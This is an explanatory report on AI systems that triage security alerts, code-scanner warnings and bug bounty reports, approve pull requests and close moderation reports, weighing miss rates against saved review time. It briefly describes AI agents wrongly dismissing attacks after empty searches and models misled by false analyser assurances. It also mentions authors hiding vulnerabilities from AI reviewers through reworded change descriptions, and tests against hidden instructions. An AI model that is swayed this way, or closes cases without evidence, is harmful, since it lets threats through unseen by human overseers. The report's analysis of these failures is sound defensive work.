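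The reduction in analysts' work means little without the miss rate. On a public dataset of staged attacks, with a standard threshold of 0.5, the same method closed 95% of alerts, including 9% of the malicious ones.

For each Sophos customer, 1.36% came to less than one wrongly closed alert per week. About 13% of the alerts in the paper's dataset went into an investigation. If the same share of the 3.1 million alerts deserved one, AACT wrongly closed roughly 5,700 across all customers. Nearly all of these belonged to incidents that also set off alerts that AACT left open. It missed two incidents altogether, both because analysts had mislabelled earlier alerts.

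Those two incidents point to a limit of the 1.36% figure. It counts a miss only when an analyst would have investigated the alert, so it leaves out attacks that both AACT and the analyst would dismiss. It also leaves out anything that earlier filters dropped before AACT scored the alerts. Two of the paper's three authors work at Sophos. Even so, this is stronger evidence than most of the field offers, since Ndichu and colleagues note that some comparable studies are only simulations.

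### Allowing no misses at all

Chen, Long and Wang (2026), in *REFINE*, set the limit on missed threats at zero. They reason that a false positive left open stays in the human queue, while a missed threat may leave an intrusion unhandled. In their system, a language model follows written triage instructions, and a second process rewrites the instructions based on the model's mistakes. Among the versions of the instructions that catch every threat in a set of 100 past alerts, REFINE picks the one that closes the largest number of harmless alerts. If no version qualifies, analysts keep the whole queue.

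Perfect recall is easy to achieve by closing nothing, so the number of closed alerts matters as well. Chen and colleagues tested REFINE on four kinds of alert at a large company, using 150 later alerts of each kind. These counts are worked out from the paper's averages over three runs:

| Kind of alert | Threats missed | Harmless alerts closed |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing emails | 0 of 66 | 28 of 84 |
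| Suspicious programs | 12 of 60 | 68 of 90 |
| Theft of login credentials | 0 of 19 | 62 of 131 |
| Contact with an attacker's server | 0 of 5 | 142 of 145 |

REFINE caught every threat in all four sets of past alerts, but it missed one in five threats in later alerts about suspicious programs. The two rival methods that also rewrite their own instructions missed 42% and 51% of the same threats, so requiring perfect recall probably reduced the misses but didn't eliminate them.

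The change over time had a milder effect on alerts about stolen credentials. The share of harmless alerts that REFINE closed fell from about 90% in the past set to 47% in the later one, mainly because new software at the company was setting off the same alarm. The instructions didn't cover these programs, so the model escalated many of the alerts they caused. This takes up analysts' time but doesn't let an attacker through.

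#### What a perfect score can support

A system that misses a share m of attacks has a (1 − m)ⁿ chance of catching all n attacks in a test. With the five threats in the last row of the table, a system that missed 45% of such attacks would still catch all five one time in twenty. To rule out a miss rate above 2% by the same standard, a team needs to test the system on 149 attacks without a miss. At one attack per 1,000 alerts, that requires about 150,000 past alerts with known outcomes.

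Published tests can be very small. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) reports perfect recall for a language-model agent tested on six alerts, apparently including four attacks. An agent that misses half of all attacks would still catch all four one time in sixteen.

These calculations also assume that future attacks will resemble those in the test, which is the weaker part of any guarantee based on them. In the test by Tsegai and colleagues, 220 of the 225 attack-related alerts came from two kinds of website scanning. AIDA missed three of those 220 and four of the other five, including one of the two alerts in which an intruder was gaining higher privileges on a machine. Five alerts are too few to establish a miss rate for other attacks, but the overall miss rate of 3.1% mainly reflects AIDA's performance on website scanning.

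In Canale's simulation, the recommended system, with Google's Gemini 4 as the final reviewer, detected 113 of 128 attacks of the types its rules were tuned on, but 14 of 81 attacks of new types. Canale attributes most of this drop to the tuned rules, so many of the new attacks never produced an alert for Gemini 4 to judge. A triage system can therefore have excellent recall on the alerts it receives while the organisation misses most new attacks.

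In three simulated periods, Gemini 4 judged 25 detected attacks and lost none. In three new periods, which Canale generated after fixing the design, it lost four of 23.

Perfect recall on a test set shows that a system caught a particular set of old attacks, often a small one. It can't guarantee that the system will catch new ones. Chen and colleagues accept this, and their design includes checks on a sample of closed alerts. Any confirmed miss triggers a rewrite of the instructions, but by then the attack has already got past the software.

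### Why agents dismiss attacks

As well as scoring an alert, a language-model agent searches the organisation's logs for related activity and then decides whether to close or escalate the alert. Tsegai and colleagues examined the records of 6,235 such investigations and found that many of the misses started with a search that returned nothing.

One method dismissed 98.6% of attack-related alerts when none of its searches returned any records, compared with 30.3% when at least one did. Four of the five methods dismissed at least 88% of such alerts after finding nothing. An empty result may only mean that the agent searched the wrong hour or machine, but the agents tended to treat it as evidence that there was no attack. Overall accuracy doesn't reveal this problem, because most alerts are harmless and closing them after an empty search is usually right.

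Asking an agent to review its own decisions introduced more errors than it corrected. In one method, the review corrected 16 wrong decisions but changed 79 right ones to wrong. In another, it corrected 25 wrong decisions but changed 132 right ones to wrong. The agents also did not investigate more thoroughly before closing an alert than before escalating it, although nobody checks the alerts they close.

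AIDA requires stronger evidence for closing an alert than for escalating it. It made 4.8 searches on average before closing an alert and 2.3 before escalating one. One agent investigates and proposes a decision, another looks for gaps in the evidence, and a third decides. The low miss rate seems to come more from how the investigating agent gathers evidence than from the other two agents. In a smaller test with 54 attack-related alerts, the investigating agent alone had the same recall as the full system, 92.6%. The other agents mostly saved analysts' time. On the main test, the deciding agent overturned 31 proposals, all of which would have escalated harmless alerts.

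The experiments used GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, so the exact rates probably don't apply to current models. In Canale's results, Gemini 4 lost 12 of 39 detected attacks when it could close any alert, which suggests that a newer model doesn't remove the problem.

Limiting which alerts the model may close helped much more. In Canale's recommended design, rare and severe signals go straight to analysts, as does any alert with a risk score of 0.9 or higher. The model receives only the rest, and it can close an alert only if it classifies it as benign with a confidence of at least 0.9. In the first three simulated periods, 102 of the 127 detected attacks went to analysts regardless of the model's output, so the model had few chances to lose an attack by mistake. False positives still fell from 17.8 to 5.8 a day. In the fresh periods, Gemini 4 lost four attacks, or 3% of those detected. A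 team can apply the same idea without a language model by listing the kinds of alert that software may never close.

### What analysts miss without the software

All these miss rates should be compared with what happens now. Investigating 100,000 alerts at 15 minutes each would take 25,000 hours, so most of them would go unread. Suppose analysts have time for 2,000. If they pick alerts at random, they will open about two of the 100 attacks. If software first closes 90,000 alerts, losing five attacks, and the analysts pick 2,000 of the remaining 10,000, they will open about 19. When analysts cannot finish the queue, that gain outweighs the five lost attacks.

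This is a good argument for scoring alerts but a weaker one for closing them. Analysts could rank all 100,000 alerts by the same scores and read the top 2,000. If the scores are any good, analysts would open the alerts for at least as many attacks as they would if the AI closed some alerts.

A model's scores need testing. *CT0* (2026) reports an experiment in which a model built for security work ranked groups of alerts, of which analysts could review about a quarter. The top quarter included 6% of the groups linked to attacks. Random selection would have included about 25%, and a crude ranking by the number of alerts in each group included 42%.

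Closing alerts, unlike ranking them, shortens the list analysts must review. This may reduce alert fatigue, the same loss of attention that too many permission prompts cause. Turcotte and colleagues considered their miss rate acceptable partly because analysts mislabel more alerts as the number rises. But they don't report how often analysts at Sophos dismissed real threats before AACT, so the size of that benefit is unknown.

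A team that reviewed every alert could still miss attacks. *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026) presents a model in which analysts judge 90% of alerts correctly. When they review every alert instead of 12% of them, detection falls from 97.1% to 88.5%, while false alarms that lead to action fall from 12.6% to 0.7%. In the model, the organisation apparently acts on alerts nobody has reviewed. In a real team, an unreviewed alert usually leads to no action, so the fall in detection doesn't show that teams should review less.

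The 2013 breach at the US retailer Target is the standard example of warnings that did not help. Security software raised alerts while attackers were stealing customers' card details, but the company didn't act on them in time. Target later said that its staff had looked at some of the activity and judged that it needed no immediate follow-up. Wei and colleagues cite the case as an example of analysts overwhelmed by noise, but by that account, staff misjudged some of the activity rather than leaving the alerts unread. Closing other alerts might have given them more time, but they would still have had to decide which warnings to take seriously. Software that learned from their decisions could have learned to close similar warnings.

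Surveys are little help in estimating how many alerts are false positives. Wei and colleagues cite research that puts the share near 99%, and industry reports that put it at 40% to 45%. Of 100,000 alerts, about 1,000 would be real by the first estimate and at least 55,000 by the second. The higher figure comes from a qualitative study of analysts' views, and one of the industry reports comes from Orca Security, which sells security software. The gap probably has more to do with what each study counted as a false positive than with a vendor's interest in making the problem look large, since the industry figure is the lower one. A team deciding whether to auto-close alerts would learn more from its own records, starting with how many of last month's alerts an analyst opened and how many of those turned out to be real.

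## Deciding which code warnings and changes may skip a human reviewer

Software teams use AI to decide which code-scanner warnings, bug reports from outsiders and proposed code changes skip human review. The default differs among the three, as do the consequences when the AI is wrong.

| Decision | Default while waiting | If the decision is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Dismiss a scanner's warning | A flaw in released code stays there, while a proposed change may be on hold | The flaw remains, and nobody is looking for it |
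| Reject an outside bug report | The flaw stays in the product | The flaw remains, and an outsider knows about it |
| Merge a change with no human approval | The change stays out of the product | The faulty change goes in |

A wrongly dismissed scanner warning is easy to overlook because nobody is waiting for an answer about it. When a company rejects a person's report of a flaw, that person can dispute the decision or publish the flaw.

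### Why dismissing a warning takes more proof

A scanner, or static analyser, looks for faults in code without running it. Its warnings include many false alarms, and teams would like AI to clear them away. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III*, point out that confirming a warning and dismissing it require different kinds of proof. If E is the set of all possible executions of a program, then

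- the bug is real if some execution in E triggers the error;
- the warning is a false alarm only if no execution in E triggers it.

One failing execution is therefore enough to confirm a bug, but a bug may remain after any number of successful ones. Testing every possible value of a single 64-bit input would take about 585 years at a billion values a second.

Li and colleagues give an example of unsafe code that looks safe, from an Android audio driver. The driver reads a count from the user, rejects any count above 16, and uses the count to control how far it writes into a list with room for 16 entries. The check comes right before the write, but the count arrives as a 64-bit number that can be negative. The value −4,294,967,279 is below 16, so it passes the check. The driver then copies it into a 32-bit variable, which keeps only the lowest 32 bits, so the count becomes 17 and the driver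 writes past the end of the list.

An AI filter and a manual review had both missed this bug, even though the vendor had already patched it. Anyone who read only those few lines could have made the same mistake.

### How EVIDENT dismisses a warning

Some analysers can prove that an error is impossible. The one that Li and colleagues use, Frama-C/Eva, works with ranges of values that cover everything a variable could hold. If no value in the range causes the error, no execution can. Such precise analysis is impractical for the whole Linux kernel, on which Android is built, but a small part of the code is often enough to settle one warning. Their system, EVIDENT, has a language model prepare that part for the analyser:

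1. The original scanner supplies the place where untrusted data enters, the operation that might fail, and the path between them.
2. The language model writes a harness, a small program that sets up what the driver needs and calls the driver's own code.
3. Every numeric input that the harness sets must cover all the values its type allows. In the audio example, the model can't decide that the count is between 0 and 16.
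4. Software checks that the harness hasn't narrowed the inputs in some other way, that the analyser reaches the suspect operation, and that the harness doesn't bypass part of the reported path. If a check fails, the model can try to repair the harness.
5. The analyser examines the harness. EVIDENT dismisses the warning only if the harness has passed every check and the analyser rules out the error.

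If anything goes wrong, for instance if the analyser runs out of time, the warning stays in the queue.

Li and colleagues tested EVIDENT on 200 warnings about Android kernel drivers, of which 40 were confirmed bugs. They compared it with BugLens, an earlier filter, and with OpenAI's coding agent Codex, both of which let the language model make the final decision. These are the results with GPT-5.5:

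| System | False alarms dismissed (of 160) | Bugs dismissed (of 40) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 124 | 18 | 73.0% |
| Codex, told to avoid misses | 123 | 11 | 76.0% |
| BugLens | 127 | 14 | 76.5% |
| EVIDENT | 102 | 0 | 71.0% |

When GPT-5.5 decided, accuracy rose by 2.0 to 5.5 percentage points, but the model missed 27.5% to 45% of the bugs. As with security alerts, accuracy mostly reflects the harmless cases, which outnumber the bugs four to one here. Across four language models, EVIDENT dismissed between 48.8% and 63.8% of the false alarms and none of the bugs. The weaker models mainly left more warnings unresolved.

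BugLens's verdicts would still make a good ranking. It kept 59 warnings, of which 26 were bugs (44%), and dismissed 141, of which 14 were bugs (10%). A reviewer who read the 59 first would find most of the bugs early and could find the other 14 by reading on. A team could also let EVIDENT dismiss the warnings it can and use a model to rank the remaining 98.

Li and colleagues then removed the restrictions to see which mattered. When GPT-5.5 could choose the input values itself and nothing checked the harness, the system dismissed nine bugs, eight of them because the model had chosen too narrow a range. With full input ranges but still no checks on the harness, the system dismissed one. When GPT-5.5 saw the analyser's results from the full system and made the final decision itself, it dismissed four bugs. It also dismissed slightly fewer false alarms than EVIDENT. In three of the four bug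 cases, it had misunderstood how the C programming language handles integers.

#### How far the result goes

Zero misses in 40 bugs is compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 7%, at 95% confidence. All four models were tested on the same bugs, so the sample is still 40, and 39 of those came from a single scanner. Li and colleagues also developed their checks on these 200 warnings, although with harnesses written by a different model.

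The analyser's proof applies to the harness, and the checks can't guarantee that the harness preserves every way of triggering the bug, since they look for the kinds of mistake the researchers had seen. The method also needs a warning with a traceable path from input to error, so it wouldn't help with a complaint that some code is confusing. Each warning took about ten minutes and cost about $0.50, which is cheap compared with an engineer's time.

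### Two other tests of AI on code warnings

In *ZeroFalse*, Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues (2025) let a language model decide which warnings to dismiss. They gave it the code along the reported path and guidance on the type of flaw. On warnings from real projects, GPT-5 dismissed 91% of the false alarms (recall), and 100% of the warnings it dismissed were false alarms (precision). Recall here does not measure the share of flaws caught.

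The published rates imply these counts for 58 warnings, of which 23 were about real flaws:

| Model | False alarms dismissed (of 35) | Real flaws dismissed (of 23) | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 32 | 0 | 0.955 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 33 | 5 | 0.904 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8 | 0 | 0.372 |

The F1 score of gpt-oss-20b is far higher than that of Gemini 2.5 Pro, even though gpt-oss-20b dismissed more than a fifth of the real flaws and Gemini dismissed none. A team choosing a filter by F1 score could easily pick the more dangerous one. GPT-5's perfect result is encouraging, but the evidence is very limited because the 23 warnings come from only five published vulnerabilities, with 11 from a single vulnerability.

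In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) tested how a language model responds to false information from an analyser. They took C and C++ functions from before and after a security fix and added notes that looked like an analyser's output. Some notes falsely stated that a missing safety check was present, while others falsely stated that an existing check was missing.

False alarms did not significantly lower accuracy in any of the 11 model configurations, because models often looked for the check and found it. False assurances lowered the detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points. One DeepSeek model disputed 80% of the false alarms but only 28% of the false assurances. When Liu and Gao explicitly asked the same model to verify each claim, it refuted 79% of the false alarms and 76% of the false assurances, which suggests that it could usually spot a false assurance but often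 didn't check without being asked.

Telling the models to be sceptical didn't reliably help. One wording raised accuracy under false assurances by 18 points in the first test, but the gain didn't hold up on new functions. Checking each claim in a separate step and then showing the model which ones had failed raised the DeepSeek model's accuracy on flawed functions from 54% to 66%. A second model improved from 78% to 84%, which could be due to chance.

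The notes were artificial, and the models saw each function without the rest of its program, so the size of the effect in a real pipeline is uncertain. The direction of the effect still matters to anyone designing a filter, because an assurance is the kind of evidence that leads to a dismissal. EVIDENT avoids some of this risk by checking the harness before it accepts the analyser's all-clear.

### Rejecting bug reports from outsiders

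Many companies run bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for reports of security flaws. AI has made such reports very easy to write. Elastic, a software company, reports in *Agents vs. agents* that it received over 1,390 of them in the first half of 2026, more than in 2024 and 2025 combined. An engineer needs 30 to 60 minutes for a typical report, so these would take roughly 700 to 1,400 hours.

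Elastic's AI tool assesses whether a report describes a real flaw and whether a realistic attacker could exploit it. A second AI review challenges the assessment. For about 30% of reports, the system then tries to reproduce the flaw on an isolated machine. It posts its findings as an internal comment, and an engineer decides. Elastic writes that it isn't comfortable letting AI close reports on its own.

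The tool agreed with Elastic's engineers on 85% of 764 past reports with known outcomes. The agreement rate doesn't show how many of the roughly 115 disagreements were valid reports that the tool rejected. Suppose that 150 of the 764 reports were valid. A tool that rejected every report would then have agreed with the engineers 80% of the time. Elastic's tool could have missed anywhere from none of the valid reports, if every disagreement was an invalid report it accepted, to 77% of them, if every disagreement was a valid report it rejected.

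Elastic found that an earlier version of the tool rejected valid reports of cross-site scripting, a flaw that lets an attacker run code in another user's browser. A sample of 300 reports had not shown how common this was, and Elastic found out only when it ran the tool on its full archive of more than 3,300. The 764 reports may have come from the same archive, which Elastic used to tune the rules, so agreement on new reports could be lower.

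Agreement between the engineer and the tool also can't show whether both rejected valid reports. Analysts' past decisions on security alerts have the same limitation. The tool's rules could reinforce such errors because they require stronger evidence for types of flaw that Elastic has rarely accepted.

Elastic argues that its tool's accuracy affects efficiency and not safety, because a person makes every final decision. That depends on engineers being willing to overrule a detailed recommendation to reject, and automation bias makes this less likely. HackerOne, the platform that receives the reports, also screens them with its own AI first, and only those it marks for validation reach Elastic's tool. Later checks can't recover a valid report that HackerOne's AI holds back, so an audit has to start with HackerOne's screening.

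In *AI Scales Bug Bounty Reports. Product Knowledge Scales Triage*, Nitu describes a tool at Splunk, which sells security software, that at first only proposed verdicts. Over two months and hundreds of test runs, Nitu compared its verdicts with human review and corrected the mismatches. Once the earlier kinds of mismatch had stopped appearing, Nitu let the tool post its verdicts to Splunk's internal tickets automatically.

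The tool needs positive evidence to reject a report. To mark a report as a duplicate, it must show that the report has the same root cause as another and affects the same operation. To reject a report because the product is working as designed, it needs support from the documentation, code, configuration or a test. If the evidence is missing or contradictory, the tool stops without a verdict. Designers could use this rule for other queues, since it prevents a failed search from counting as a reason to reject a case.

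Nitu tracks changed verdicts, reopened cases and wrongly matched duplicates, but gives no rates for them. Known mismatches disappeared, which shows that the corrections worked but is little evidence about errors that nobody had noticed. Splunk's staff still decide on payments and talk to the people who sent the reports. Nitu writes that a person reviews the evidence, but also that people "review exceptions". If staff come to read only the exceptions, a posted verdict of "false positive" will in practice end human review of the case, even if the software doesn't change.

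AI triage may still be better than closing a bounty programme or no longer paying for reports. Nitu reports that one company, Superthread, closed its bounty programme after low-quality or automated submissions overwhelmed such programmes, and that the curl software project stopped paying for reports.

### AI that comments and AI that approves

AI code review can mean commenting on a change or approving it, and the two carry very different risks. According to *How we taught AI to approve pull requests (not just review them)*, an article by the software company Customer.io, most tools only comment, so a person still has to approve every change. Customer.io's system can approve changes within set limits and passes the others to people.

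The same AI can play both roles. Stark describes an AI agent at the software company Ona that reviews every pull request. Low-risk changes need no other review. For the rest, the agent points out simple problems before a colleague opens the change.

Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) describes AI reviewers that comment on changes, approve them or block them. They lean towards approval, so a single warning in an otherwise clean change doesn't block it, and a person can override a block by writing "break glass". An AI approval lets a change skip human review only if the project's merge rules accept it in place of a person's approval, so it helps to read those rules before judging a system.

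Companies that let AI approve changes usually say, as Meta does, that they don't have enough human review capacity. North writes in *Review is the bottleneck now* that an engineer with a coding agent can open as many as ten pull requests in a day.

#### What may skip review

At the web-hosting company Vercel, 58% of pull requests in its largest code repository now merge without a human reviewer, according to *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review*. The figure at Intercom, a customer-service software company, is 19%, according to *AI is approving our pull requests*. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* reports that Meta's RADAR system had merged more than 331,000 changes.

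| Company | May skip human review | Goes to a person |
|---|---|---|
| Vercel | Styling, documentation, tests, switched-off features | Payments, logins, security, infrastructure, any change to 100 or more files |
| Intercom | Small changes that pass several AI checks | Large, complex or broad changes |
| Meta | Low-risk changes from approved automated tools, and some very low-risk changes by employees | Open-source code, code under financial-reporting rules, anything with a risk signal |

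Vercel's classifier must quote evidence from the change before it gives a rating. If it finds no evidence of risk, it rates the change as low-risk. EVIDENT has the opposite rule and keeps a warning in the queue until there is proof that it is harmless. Vercel reports that the classifier flags 92% of security changes and 93% of changes that affect data integrity, so the remaining 8% and 7% could skip review unless another rule catches them. One such rule requires a person to review every change to certain protected files, whatever the classifier's rating.

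A change's author can also influence an AI reviewer. Liu and Gao cite an experiment in which researchers hid 32 of 33 real vulnerabilities from AI review by repeatedly refining the descriptions of the changes. Vercel never automatically approves changes from first-time contributors, and it tests the classifier against three kinds of hidden instruction before each release.

Intercom refuses to approve large changes, which gives engineers a reason to split them up. Small changes are easier to understand and undo, but a risky change can also be made in small steps that each look harmless. A system that scores each step separately may approve them all.

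Meta has the most elaborate rules, with different limits on *RADAR*'s risk score for different kinds of change. By default, an employee's change must be in the lowest-risk 5% to qualify, and its author can then merge it before anyone reviews it. A colleague reviews it later unless it also passes a stricter set of checks. For changes written by AI from a standard set of instructions, the limit is the lowest-risk 20%, or 50% if those instructions have had no production incidents, few reversals and few rejections by people in the past 60 days.

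Changes from Meta's automated tools merge after a delay unless a person rejects them first, whereas code usually merges only after someone approves it. The delay offers little protection if the reviewers are busy.

#### What the evidence shows

Meta reports that *RADAR*'s changes were reversed a third as often as other changes and caused production incidents a fiftieth as often. But *RADAR* selects changes that look safe, so they might have caused just as few incidents with no review at all. The paper acknowledges that the comparison isn't a causal estimate. Meta also had experts examine the incidents, and they apparently concluded that a human reviewer wouldn't have caught any of them. This addresses more directly whether human review would have prevented the incidents, though the experts were judging in hindsight.

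Meta later raised one of *RADAR*'s limits from the lowest-risk 25% of changes to the lowest-risk 50%. The paper concludes that safety didn't suffer, but it gives only overall rates, not separate rates for before and after the increase. The newly admitted changes are by definition riskier than those already allowed, and a problem among them could be hidden in overall rates that include a large number of very safe changes.

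Intercom's evidence on approval comes from a pilot of just over 100 changes. None were reversed, but with so few changes, the true reversal rate could still be nearly 3%. Across its server code, engineers reversed 0.53% of AI-written changes and 5.39% of human-written ones. This comparison is by who wrote the code, not who approved it, and people may give AI the easier tasks.

Vercel made the best comparison, between low-risk changes that skipped review and low-risk changes that people reviewed anyway. It reversed none of the 671 unreviewed changes and 2 of the 513 reviewed ones. The difference could easily be chance, and engineers chose which changes to have reviewed, so they may have sent the ones they were less sure of. Still, Vercel's figures suggest a reversal rate below about 0.6% for unreviewed changes, so skipping review is unlikely to be causing many ordinary breakages.

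The human review that Vercel gave up had often been cursory. Before the experiment, people approved more than half of all pull requests without a comment. Reviewers' workload then fell from 13 pull requests a week to about five, and they raised security concerns on 27.2% of high-risk changes, up from 6.3%. This suggests that people catch more on a shorter list, unlike in Yan's small test with 18 agent actions. However, the AI had also started posting warnings on high-risk changes, which may have prompted some of those concerns. People still approved about 12% of high-risk changes with barely a look, the same share as before.

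Vercel also introduced automatic approval gradually. The classifier first rated changes without affecting anything, while the team spent about three weeks correcting its instructions. Engineers could then see the ratings and dispute them. After that stage, changes with a low rating could skip review. Vercel had decided beforehand to stop the experiment if reversals or rollbacks tripled, or if the engineers came to oppose it.

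#### Tracing a fault to its approval

Vercel traces each rollback to the change that caused it. During the experiment, no automatically approved change caused a rollback. The only rollback that involved an incident came from a change that the AI had rated high-risk and a person had approved.

This kind of tracing requires a record made at the time of approval. Intercom labels and logs every AI approval, along with the review comments and test results. Ona keeps the agent's review with the code, next to the name of the engineer who merged it, and treats a switch to another AI model as a policy change that a senior manager must approve. If a team finds a fault but doesn't know which model and rules approved the change, it can't look for other faults that were missed in the same way. Even with good records, it can be hard to tell which change caused an incident when several went live at about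 the same time, as Meta notes.

These methods work best for faults that show up quickly. A broken page leads to a reversal within hours, but a security flaw may go unnoticed until somebody exploits or reports it, perhaps years later. Until then, the flawed change counts as a success in the reversal rate, and Meta's 60-day record would show nothing wrong with the instructions that produced it. A low reversal rate is therefore fairly good evidence that styling changes can skip review, but poor evidence that code handling logins can.

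## How a shortage of reviewers turned ranking into removal in content moderation

Vercel decided in advance which code changes nobody had to read. In content moderation, reports can go unread without anyone making a decision about them, because more arrive than reviewers can handle and software closes the rest. Meta's handling of reports is unusually well documented, largely because its Oversight Board, which reviews some of the company's hardest moderation decisions, publishes much of what the company tells it. The Board chooses cases for their importance, so its cases can show that something happened at Meta but not how often.

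### The ranking and the pandemic

Facebook's reviewers once took reported posts in order of arrival. *How We Review Content* (King and Gotimer, 2020), by two of the company's directors, describes the ranking that replaced this. It already used the three factors Meta lists today: severity, speed of spread and likelihood of a violation. Meta says reviewers had been spending most of their time on user reports, too many of them about minor or harmless posts. Many of those decisions also did little to improve the software, which learns from what reviewers decide. These reasons would justify a ranking even at a company with enough reviewers for every report.

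The shortage came in March 2020. According to Axios' *Facebook's content-review black hole*, Facebook warned that it had too few moderators, that AI would sort more of the reports, and that no person would look at some of them. Julie Inman Grant, Australia's online safety regulator, told Axios that Facebook's outsourced moderators couldn't view reported material from home.

Meta later said that its software had closed some appeals that "were not prioritized for review". According to the Board, the software also used a variety of criteria to close some users' reports, and kept open those that might be "high-risk". Under this measure, cases given a low priority received no human review.

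In August 2020, King and Gotimer's article announced something similar as normal policy. From then on, software would act first on all types of violation, and reviewers would be "less likely to review lower severity reports" about posts that few people were seeing or sharing. This is a cutoff, although the article doesn't specify where it is. Reviewers would spend more time on appeals instead. This was reasonable, since an appeal can correct a wrongly closed report, but the pandemic software also closed appeals.

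Ryan Barnes, a product manager at Facebook, gave reporters a more reassuring account. VentureBeat's *Facebook's redoubled AI efforts won't stop the spread of harmful content* quotes Barnes as telling them that all content violations still received "some substantial human review" and that the software helped to prioritise. This may be true if Barnes meant every type of violation, but it can't be true of every reported post, given what Meta later told the Board.

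In June 2023, Facebook was still telling some users that it hadn't been able to review their report because of high volume. Meta declined to tell Axios how many reports this affected. The Axios reporter had flagged anti-transgender comments on their own post, and Facebook took none of them down. It found no violation in some and didn't review others. When the reporter contacted Facebook's press office, the company removed all but three for breaking its rules. The removed comments included at least one that Facebook hadn't reviewed and others that it had cleared, so lack of review was only part of the problem.

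### The Holocaust denial case

The clearest account of the pandemic measure comes from a case about a single Instagram post. In September 2020, a user with about 9,000 followers posted a cartoon meme with false claims about the Holocaust, such as that six million Jewish people could not have died. The Oversight Board's announcement of the case and its later decision give most of this sequence:

| Date | Event |
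|---|---|
| 8 September 2020 | The user posts the meme |
| By 12 October 2020 | Users report it four times. Software handles three of the reports, and a reviewer finds no violation on the other |
| 12 October 2020 | Meta explicitly bans Holocaust denial |
| After the ban | Users report it twice more. Software handles one report, and a reviewer finds no violation on the other |
| May 2023 | A user who has reported the post appeals, and software closes the appeal |
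| Later in 2023 | The Board takes the case, and Meta takes the post down |

Software handled four of the six reports. It classified some as harmless and closed others under the pandemic rules, but the Board doesn't say how many of each. People handled the other two. The reviewer who cleared the post before the rules explicitly banned Holocaust denial may have applied them correctly, but the one who cleared it afterwards clearly made a mistake.

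That later review took place in May 2023, according to The Hill's *Meta urged to better track enforcement of Holocaust denial content*. A person misjudged the post, the user who had reported it appealed, and software closed the appeal, so no second person could correct the decision. Appeals were meant to catch such errors, but the measure taken to cope with the reviewer shortage had disabled that step. More reviewers alone might not have changed the outcome, since another reviewer could have made the same mistake.

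Neither Meta nor the Board explains why the appeal had a low priority. This may be because Meta's ranking favours posts that are spreading fast, and the meme was nearly three years old with only about 1,000 views.

The Board was concerned that a pandemic measure was still closing appeals more than three years after it began. It asked Meta to confirm publicly whether it had ended all such measures, and when. Meta replied in March 2024, in its *Holocaust Denial Post*, that it no longer used automation to make up for the pandemic shortage. It said the software's configuration had changed, but the internal "COVID-19" label had stayed because it would have been technically difficult to replace.

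That explains the label but not what the software does under its new configuration, and the reply gives no dates. It does show that software still acted on some appeals. Users whose appeals it handled no longer saw the message about the pandemic, which had at least hinted that the company was short of people. Instead, Meta told them that this was "a standard decision made by our technology as intended".

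The Board also found that Meta couldn't measure how accurately it enforced this rule, because reviewers labelled such posts as hate speech without recording that they denied the Holocaust. Meta agreed to analyse a selection of markets, but otherwise kept measuring Holocaust denial together with other harmful stereotypes. Average accuracy across a broad category can be high even when moderation regularly misses one kind of post in it.

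### Reports that close after 48 hours

Another rule at Meta closed reports based only on their age. The Oversight Board's *Explicit AI Images of Female Public Figures* (2024) describes a fake nude image of a woman resembling an Indian public figure, which a user reported to Instagram as pornography. Nobody reviewed the report within 48 hours, so software closed it. When the user appealed, software closed the appeal too. Meta took the image down only after the Board chose the case.

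Auto-closing also affects people who want a post back. The same decision covers an image resembling an American public figure. Software had taken it down because it matched an image Meta had banned. The person who posted it appealed, and software closed that appeal too. The takedown was correct, so closing the appeal did no harm.

Meta told the Board that it ranks posts for review by signals such as spread and severity, and that it automatically closes any report that nobody has reviewed within 48 hours. The Board's decision, reproduced by CYRILLA, an online collection of digital rights law, concerned a post that had been online for nearly two years before anyone reported it. The report expired, and Meta took the post down for bullying and harassment only after the Board intervened.

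Columbia Global Freedom of Expression's *Sudan's Rapid Support Forces Video Captive* (2024) describes a similar case, in which Facebook users reported a post connected with the Rapid Support Forces, a Sudanese paramilitary group, shortly after it appeared. Meta didn't prioritise the reports for human review and closed an appeal without reviewing it.

An expiry rule can also hide a shortage of reviewers from the people who manage the queue. Suppose 10,000 reports arrive each day, reviewers read the 2,000 with the highest scores, and software closes the rest after 48 hours. The queue settles at about 16,000 open reports. If half of the reviewers left, it would settle at about 18,000. Without expiry, the original team's backlog would grow by 8,000 a day and pass 200,000 within a month, which managers would presumably notice.

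The Board criticised the automatic closure of appeals about sexual images and added that even a 48-hour wait can do harm. It also acknowledged that it didn't have enough information about Meta's use of auto-closing in general. (In the EU, the Digital Services Act now requires qualified staff to supervise decisions on such appeals.)

Review can be slow even when a case didn't fall below a cutoff. In the Oversight Board's *Account Ban for Targeting Public Figures* (2026), an Instagram account with more than 70,000 followers posted two images of a journalist with a bullseye over her face. Meta didn't review either threat promptly. The journalist complained to Meta employees she knew, who got the account reviewed. That review led Meta to remove a post insulting her, but Meta acted on the threats only after the employees raised her complaint again.

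The Board doesn't give a cause for the original delay. It suggests that unclear guidance for reviewers may explain why Meta failed to act at several points, which would be a problem of judgement more than capacity. The case is better evidence about who can get a case reopened. The Board concluded that a user without the journalist's connections would have had no recourse, and the Axios reporter also got a result through a channel most users don't have.

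### Language models in place of reviewers

By 2025, Meta was using language models to take some posts out of review queues based on their content. Its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* says the models did this "in certain circumstances" when Meta was "highly confident" that the posts broke no rule. According to the company, this let reviewers "prioritize their expertise on content that's more likely to violate".

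Taking posts out of the queue removes them from review, although Meta presents it as a help to prioritisation. Both descriptions are accurate, because the remaining posts move up. The report doesn't include the number of posts that left the queues or the share that were harmful.

Meta had also begun to rely more on user reports before acting on less severe violations. It had raised the score its software needed to remove a post, because it estimated that one or two in every ten takedowns in December 2024 had been mistakes. But King and Gotimer had written in 2020 that people would be less likely to read reports of less severe violations. A cruel but not extreme post could therefore stay up until a user reported it, and remain up afterward if nobody read the report.

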